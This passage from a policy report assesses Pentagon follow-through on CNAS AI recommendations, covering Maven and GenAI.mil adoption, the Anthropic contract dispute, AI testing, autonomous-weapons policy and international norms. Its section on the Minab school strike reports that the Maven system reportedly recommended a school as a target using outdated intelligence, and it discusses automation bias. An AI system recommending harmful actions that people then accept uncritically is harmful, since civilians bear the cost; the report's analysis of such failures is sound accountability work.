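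The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Mazol, who linked the increase to the war with Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, also reports that the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a "program of record", with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October.

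Some evidence suggests that Maven has been useful as well as popular. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The count is vague and comes from an official responsible for the system, but replacing old tools is better evidence of usefulness than adding accounts. Replacing them with Maven also makes the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir, whereas its cloud contract spreads the work among four companies.

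### Generative AI for three million people

The Pentagon was more cautious with generative AI at first. In August 2023, the deputy secretary set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to test large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommend uses for them.

The task force found many promising uses, but the trials were hard to expand. Models made things up, and the Pentagon had few good ways to test them. The Pentagon was also short of computing power, its buying rules suited hardware better than software, and its security approvals were too slow for a technology that changed quickly. The CDAO recommended closing the task force and giving its work to permanent offices. It also advised the Pentagon to use commercial products where it could, and to save its own research for military tasks those products could not do.

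The Pentagon largely followed that advice. In June and July 2025, the CDAO signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The CDAO also runs Tradewind, a marketplace meant to speed up AI contracts, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026.

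Mazol said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly models the military had developed. By September 2026, according to Harper, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 were using it almost every day.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with these. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users, three times Mazol's later figure for regular use. The 1.5 million was probably the number of people who had ever tried the platform. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than the total Mazol had announced two days earlier, so the two officials may have been counting different things.

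Growth may also have slowed. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the platform already had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, so by Mazol's count it gained few users over the summer.

Everyone in the department has access to GenAI.mil, but just over half have opened it, and about one in six use it regularly. Regular use suggests that people find it helpful, though some may use it because Michael has encouraged them to.

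The available examples show how people use GenAI.mil more clearly than whether it helps them. Staff had built 100,000 software agents by April 2026. Officials have used the tool to write reports for Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). A special team has been streamlining work in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). A comparison of the speed and quality of the same work with and without AI would be more informative.

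The Pentagon is still short of computing power. Stanley said in September 2026 that AI was "getting put into everything" and that the department lacked the capacity to run it all, so staff should use smaller models where they were good enough. Mazol added that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to pay for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

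### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, one of its four main AI suppliers, broke down in early 2026. The company, which makes the Claude models, had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a small news site's summary of a court opinion.

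Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do for surveillance. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. So the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts and got opposite results.

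In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order blocked a wider campaign that included telling other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barring military contractors from unrelated business with it. But the Pentagon can still stop using Claude, according to the commentary newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

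On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its own systems and those of its contractors, according to Bot Mutiny.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

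The dispute has not cut the Pentagon off from commercial AI, since Google, OpenAI and xAI all supply GenAI.mil. Google's history suggests that companies can change their minds about military work. It left Maven in 2018, dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and supplied GenAI.mil's first model ten months later. But when Google left Maven, the Pentagon did not try to exclude it from other defence work. If companies now expect punishment for setting conditions, some may accept terms they dislike, while others may avoid military work altogether.

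Item 7 is rated "carried out". It is also marked "already under way" because Maven began before the task force made its recommendations. The Pentagon has expanded Maven far beyond its 2018 size and made commercial AI models available to its whole workforce, and it continued to do both after its break with Anthropic.

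## Did the Pentagon follow the advice on testing, weapons and international norms?

CNAS wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but in July 2018 its staff warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries neglect safety to be first. Three of the ten items were meant to reduce that risk. They cover testing, the use of weapons in combat, and rules agreed with other countries.

### Testing AI before use

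The July 2018 paper called for more research into making AI "robust, reliable, and explainable". CNAS also wanted systems that could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and red teams to attack each tool before the government deployed it. NSCAI devoted a chapter of its final report to testing, with the aim of "justified confidence" in AI systems.

The Pentagon began with principles. In February 2020, the secretary of defense adopted five that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed. They require AI to be:

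- **responsible:** people use judgement and remain answerable for what the system does;
- **equitable:** the department tries to limit unintended bias;
- **traceable:** staff understand how the system works and can audit it;
- **reliable:** the system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life;
- **governable:** people can switch the system off if it misbehaves.

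The fourth principle is closest to what CNAS wanted, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. In June 2022, the Pentagon published a plan for putting the principles into practice. A month later, the CDAO issued a short guide, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), which told programmes to plan tests from the first design choices and to continue them after a system enters service. The CDAO reasoned that nobody can test a complex AI system in every condition it will meet, and that many systems keep changing.

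In a 2023 study of the Air Force, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called earlier testing "notoriously under-resourced". They concluded that the service could not successfully build AI into its systems without much better testing.

The Pentagon has used red teams at least sometimes. In a 2024 pilot, the CDAO had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts test chatbots that the military might use in medicine, and they reported over 800 possible flaws. CNAS had recommended this kind of exercise, but the pilot was a trial in one field, not a routine step before deployment.

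In February 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance for testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. A month later, Josh Wallin of CNAS published a report on the gaps that remained. According to CNAS (2025), he recommended "rigorous, testable metrics" for compliance with the Pentagon's five-year-old principles. He also wanted contracts to require suppliers to share more about how they design their systems, and the department to provide simulations that it had checked against reality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a similar gap, a lack of standard safety benchmarks that the Pentagon can enforce.

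At the launch of Wallin's report, Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, warned that rushing AI into the field for fear of losing to China would be "risky" because soldiers would then discover the faults in battle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

The Pentagon then moved in the direction he had warned against. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing (realistic trials of weapons before full production) to shrink from 94 staff to 46. His January 2026 AI strategy listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and let a team waive requirements not set by law. Its premise was that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. That may be true of software that drafts memos, but it is much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets.

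The score for item 8 is "partly carried out", with the note "already under way". DARPA had been funding research on explainable AI since 2017. The Pentagon wrote principles and guidance and tried red teams, but it never made them a general requirement, and it has since cut its testing staff.

### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon finds and hits a target, or a specific group of targets, that a person has picked. Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets by itself.

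A heat-seeking missile fired at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous. The Patriot air defence system is autonomous in its automatic mode, when it can engage incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Neither kind of weapon needs modern AI. Robert Work traced American weapons with autonomous functions back to a 1943 torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines.

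In the 2021 weapons principles, published by CNAS, Work argued that the directive did not explain precisely enough how a person's decision to use such a weapon relates to what the weapon does next. He proposed seven principles for combat. The table compares them with the 2023 directive and shows whether the 2012 version already had similar text.

| Work's principle, in brief | Directive 3000.09 in 2023 | In the 2012 version? |
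|---|---|---|
| 1. A responsible human chain of command guides every use | Those who authorise, direct or operate weapons must act with care and within the law | Yes |
| 2. Only people decide to start an attack that may kill | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but has no rule this explicit | Yes, the same phrase |
| 3. Responsibility can't pass to machines | Staff remain responsible, under the 2020 ethical principles | No |
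| 4. Users know enough about the weapon, the target and any civilians nearby | Requires training and clear controls, and says less about knowledge of the target | Mostly |
| 5. Once a person starts an attack, the weapon may finish it within set limits | Allows this, with limits on time and area | Yes, except the limit on area |
| 6. Constant human supervision is optional | Does not require it | Yes |
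| 7. Commanders act on signs of malfunction, and someone investigates unintended attacks on civilians | Requires monitoring after fielding, but has no explicit duty to investigate such attacks | Partly |

### Should a person supervise every step?

Work's fifth and sixth principles are the most disputed. Some critics argue that "meaningful" human control requires a person who can halt the weapon at any stage of an attack. Work answered with the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that glides over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle on its own. The attacks follow within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. He thought a rule requiring such supervision might lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which would endanger more civilians.

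The example shows that supervising every step is sometimes impractical, but Work's position is easy to defend here because a person has already chosen the vehicles and little can change in a few seconds. Critics have better reason to worry about weapons that search a wide area for a long time, because civilians may enter the area after the person who launched the weapon can no longer check it.

Work's own history of these weapons supports that concern. The Pentagon developed and tested LOCAAS, a small loitering missile that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It never fielded the weapon because leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong target would grow with the area and duration of the search. Work cited the decision as evidence that the Pentagon was careful, but it is also evidence that a human decision at launch isn't always enough.

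Two weeks after Work's paper appeared, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and for limits on the rest. This is a stronger position for critics than a demand to supervise every step, because the CBU-105 would not necessarily fall under either ban and so isn't a counterexample to it.

NSCAI sided with Work in a chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because countries could not agree on how to define them, inspectors could not verify compliance without seeing the weapons' code, and Russia and China would probably cheat. They also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to keep its own weapons safe and lawful.

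Parts of the two texts are nearly identical. Both describe a blanket requirement for human control of every step as "neither realistic nor desirable", then give the same warning about unguided weapons. Work helped lead the commission, so this agreement is not independent. But NSCAI's chapter adds the useful qualification that a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need human approval more often than one operating underwater, where there are few civilians and conditions change less.

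### The 2023 directive

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, annotated the new text line by line for CNAS in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He found that the directive's central requirement and its definition of an autonomous weapon had not changed in substance.

Some changes made the policy stricter. The old version limited how long a weapon could operate, and the new one also limits where. If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets, it must go through review again. The directive defines a "specific target group" for the first time. The group can be a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a certain model, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model counts as autonomous.

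Other changes loosened the policy. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, rather than "ensure" it. Commanders can now place some supervised defensive weapons on uncrewed vehicles without special approval.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases, and only one of the senior officials now has to request the waiver. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt from the review if they attack objects and not people. This distinction partly matches the Red Cross's concern about autonomous weapons that target people.

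Requests for review go to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed after leaving CNAS. He had also commented on a draft of Work's principles. The Pentagon may therefore have known about the principles when it revised the directive, but the new text reflects little of them. The changes that match Work's ideas are the limit on geographic area, the monitoring of weapons in service, and the link to ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted before he wrote his.

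The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. The organisation responsible for autonomous warfare is changing faster than the policy. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that Hegseth announced plans in September for the command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, officials set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

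Item 9 is rated "partly carried out", with the note "already under way". The Pentagon's policy is compatible with most of Work's principles, but mainly because he built on a directive that was already more than eight years old. The revised directive doesn't contain his clearest additions, which were the rule on who may start a lethal attack and the duty to investigate mistakes.

### The strike on a school in Minab

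Work predicted that AI would reduce mistaken attacks. He cited a study which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. People had made most of those errors. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and Work thought better automation might have prevented it.

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 tested AI in targeting on a large scale. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the number of schoolchildren killed at 123. A United Nations mission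 counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The main reported cause of the Minab school strike is old intelligence. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but the military had not properly updated its record. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's AI system and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm also contributed. In its headline, IBTimes UK blames the AI system alone, which goes further than the findings it reports.

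The role of AI is still unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to O'Connor, former officials say that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true if the software worked as designed but recommended the school because of an outdated record, and a person then approved the recommendation.

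If so, Minab exposes a gap in Work's argument more than it refutes his prediction. He was writing mainly about weapons that recognise their targets better and hit them more accurately, but accuracy doesn't help when the military has mistaken a school for a legitimate target. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. Maven is probably one of these, so the directive's reviews may not apply to software that recommends thousands of targets.

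In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (January 2021), Horowitz and Scharre warned that pressure to act faster than an enemy could also affect software that only advises people, and they described "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

One strike can't show whether AI reduces mistakes overall. That would require comparing error rates with and without AI, and the Pentagon has not published such a comparison. Even a lower error rate might not save lives if AI also allows many more attacks. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the number of strikes, mistakes would rise by half. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

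Work's seventh principle, which is easier to check, requires an investigation of any unintended attack on civilians by a weapon with autonomous functions, and lists "faulty intelligence" among the possible causes. The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the strike on a school in Iran in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN's reporting. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

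The Pentagon has followed the principle as Work wrote it, since he asked for an investigation but not for its publication. This is a weakness in the principle, because nobody outside the government can tell whether the inquiry found the causes or whether commanders have corrected them.

### Leadership on international norms

In July 2018, CNAS staff asked the United States to take the lead on norms for the safe use of military AI, together with "like-minded allies". In their January 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre explored what countries might agree to. They concentrated on confidence-building measures, steps that make accidental war less likely without banning any weapon. CNAS offered these as ideas to study, not as firm recommendations:

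- an agreement on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near foreign forces, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union;
- markings or signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is;
- areas that autonomous systems may not enter;
- shared standards for testing;
- human control of every decision to launch nuclear weapons.

The first idea has an advantage over a ban because other countries can see whether a drone keeps its distance from their ships, even though they can't see its code. NSCAI adopted the idea two months later and cited the CNAS paper, which is unusually direct evidence that CNAS influenced the commission. NSCAI also wanted the United States to promise publicly that only people would authorise nuclear strikes, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

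The government acted on some of this advice. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. The United States, Russia and China have not reached an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

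The largest American effort was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. It commits countries to legal reviews, testing, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, and training to reduce automation bias. These commitments resemble existing Pentagon policies, so the United States was largely asking other countries to adopt its own rules. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration. It isn't binding, and neither Russia nor China has joined.

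The United States supported the joint statements at the first two international summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States and China both declined to sign the statement at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

Minab may make it harder to regain the lead. Horowitz and Scharre had warned that a country which proclaims AI ethics while acting "without regard for civilian casualties" could discredit the norm itself. The Pentagon has not released findings that would help show whether that describes Minab.

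The score for item 10 is "carried out and later reversed" because CNAS had asked the United States to lead, but at the 2026 summit the United States declined to sign a new statement and left leadership to others. Declining to sign did not amount to withdrawing from the 2023 declaration.
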